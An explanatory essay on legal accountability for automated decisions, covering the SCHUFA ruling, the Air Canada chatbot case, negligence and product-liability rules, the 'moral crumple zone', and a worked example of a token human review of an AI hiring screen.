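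In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if a bank "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to grant a loan. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had given a woman a poor score before a bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in people's legal protection, because the agency would say it had not decided and the bank could not explain the score.

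The judgment means that splitting a workflow between two companies doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22. A software company that scores job applicants could be making the decision itself if its customers almost always follow the score. The court did not say how closely customers have to follow the score for this to apply. The referring German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case, so it is less clear whether Article 22 would cover a score that recruiters often set aside.

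As with the two clerks, an approval rate alone isn't enough to answer the question. Better evidence would be how long a recruiter spent on each application, what was on the screen, and whether they reversed wrong proposals. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so firms should check the current text.

### Who pays after harm

None of these duties directly settles who compensates an injured person. The answer can be simple when a firm's own system misinforms a customer, as a small Canadian case shows. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that customers could claim the bereavement discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Air Canada refused to pay because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel.

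Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

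The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal did not consider whether the chatbot's supplier owed the airline anything. But its reasoning would extend easily to an agent that promises a customer a refund. The customer could hold the deploying organisation to the statement, and that organisation would then have to recover the money from its suppliers, if its contracts allow.

Cases are harder when a reviewer approved the harmful action. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary in the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology*'s Digest, starts from a formula that American courts use to judge whether someone was careless. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

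*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Htin argues that *B* is nearly impossible to define for human oversight. If a hospital buys a tool because it finds tumours that doctors can't see, a doctor can't check its findings at any price.

Like the earlier rule for when a review is worth its cost, the formula must also account for the share of errors a review catches. For the manufacturer's payments, *P* × *L* is $10 and a review costs $1. If the clerk catches only 5% of wrong payments, a review prevents an average loss of only $0.50. A court that compared the $1 cost with the whole $10 would treat skipping the review as negligent, even though the review costs more than it saves.

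Htin proposes separate duties:

- **Deployers** would have to design the reviewer's job around what people can do. For example, a judge might write down his or her reasoning before seeing a risk score. Deployers would also have to train reviewers on the system's failures, as well as on its normal use.
- **Developers** would have to show that their system is robust and that people can oversee it. If it caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume negligence unless the developer had followed a recognised standard for managing risk.
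- **Both** would have to monitor the system after release and report failures, so that a risk one firm has discovered becomes one that others should guard against.

This division gives each party duties it can carry out. Htin also argues that a developer can often prevent harm more cheaply than all its customers separately, which is the same advantage of scale that platforms have. The developer's defence is the weak point, because a company could document every step of a risk-management standard and still ship an approval screen on which reviewers miss most errors. Requiring the results of a test with real reviewers would fix much of this problem.

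Another option is strict liability, under which the maker pays for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful. Htin objects that this would discourage innovation and open-source development. The EU nevertheless applies strict liability to defective products, and its revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Htin describes the Directive as presuming that the defect caused the harm when an AI system is too complex for the claimant to explain. The claimant must also show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The Directive mainly covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so a $500 overpayment or a discriminatory rejection would not qualify by itself.

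In the United States, rules on oversight and liability vary by state. California's privacy regulations give people rights over automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing, and businesses that already automate these decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules don't apply if a person involved in the decision knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is close to the European test for whether a person's approval is merely token.

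A Texas law in force since January 2026 protects developers who follow a recognised risk framework, according to Htin. A California proposal, SB 833, would require real-time monitoring and human approval before AI acts in critical infrastructure. Courts can also extend older laws. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against a maker of hiring software, on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

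### The moral crumple zone

The person who approved an action is often the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over the system.

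One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators. A light on their control panel went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve, so they believed the valve had closed when it was actually stuck open. A payment screen that shows "paid" as soon as a clerk clicks "approve" has the same fault.

Htin gives the more recent example of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software misclassified her. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver was at fault for looking away, but Uber had also given one person the job of watching for rare failures, which people do badly.

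Reviewers sometimes face blame whatever they decide. Htin describes social workers who use software to assess risks to children. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child is hurt, and for discrimination if they follow it and it discriminates.

The case for naming a human decision-maker is still strong. An injured person needs someone who can be held responsible, and a firm that names no one can blame the software, as Air Canada tried to do. Reviewers who are named on a decision may also have more reason to refuse a bad one, but none of the experiments on reviewers tested whether being named makes them catch more errors.

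These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the named person doesn't have to be the reviewer. The manager who sets each reviewer's caseload and can switch the system off has far more control than the reviewer does. Naming that manager keeps accountability clear without placing it on a reviewer who had 45 seconds per case.

### A hiring screen

Suppose a European retailer builds a tool to screen job applications. Its programmers connect a general language model to the application system and instruct it to compare each applicant with the job description. The tool proposes rejecting 800 of the 1,000 applications received each month. A recruiter has to approve every rejection, so the retailer describes its hiring as "human-led".

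The tool is high-risk because it filters applications and evaluates candidates, and the recruiter's approval doesn't change that. The retailer is the provider because it developed the system and put it into service under its own name. It is also the deployer, so it has to staff the oversight as well as design it. The model's supplier has to agree in writing to give the retailer the information it needs.

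The answer could change if the retailer had used a ready-made assistant instead of building a tool. If the assistant was not already high-risk, using it for hiring would make the retailer the provider. If it was already high-risk because its maker had promoted it for hiring, the retailer might be only a deployer, as long as it did not put its own name on the assistant or substantially modify it.

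If the tool is running before the AI Act's duties start, those duties will apply only if its design later changes significantly. It isn't clear whether replacing the language model would count as a significant change. Firms replace models often, so the retailer would be unwise to build a hiring process that is lawful only while the model stays the same.

The GDPR already applies. The recruiter has ten hours a month for the 800 proposed rejections, or 45 seconds each. The screen shows a score, a one-sentence reason and an "approve" button. The recruiter may overrule the tool but rarely opens an application. The recruiter's review is probably a token approval, so the retailer is making 800 automated decisions a month and needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. Consent would be a weak basis, because applicants who want the job can hardly refuse.

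Reading each application for four minutes would take about 53 hours. The retailer could pay for those hours, or have the tool propose fewer rejections. It could also have the tool rank applications so the recruiter reads the most promising first. But if the recruiter fills every vacancy before reaching the bottom of the list, the score still determines the outcome for the applicants the recruiter never reached.

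The Commission's draft treats software that confirms a professional licence against an official register as a narrow procedural task, which is exempt from the high-risk duties. In its example, staff follow up any problem by hand. If the retailer's software instead rejected everyone whose licence it couldn't find, someone could lose a job because of a misspelt name, and the rejection would be a solely automated decision under the GDPR.

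To test whether the recruiter's approval is a real check, the retailer could add 20 fictitious applications with strong qualifications, mark them for rejection and count how many of those rejections the recruiter overturns. If the recruiter overturns only two, the retailer has evidence that its description of its hiring process is inaccurate, and it should change the process before rejecting anyone else. It should not discipline the recruiter for missing the other 18, because it allowed only 45 seconds to review each application.
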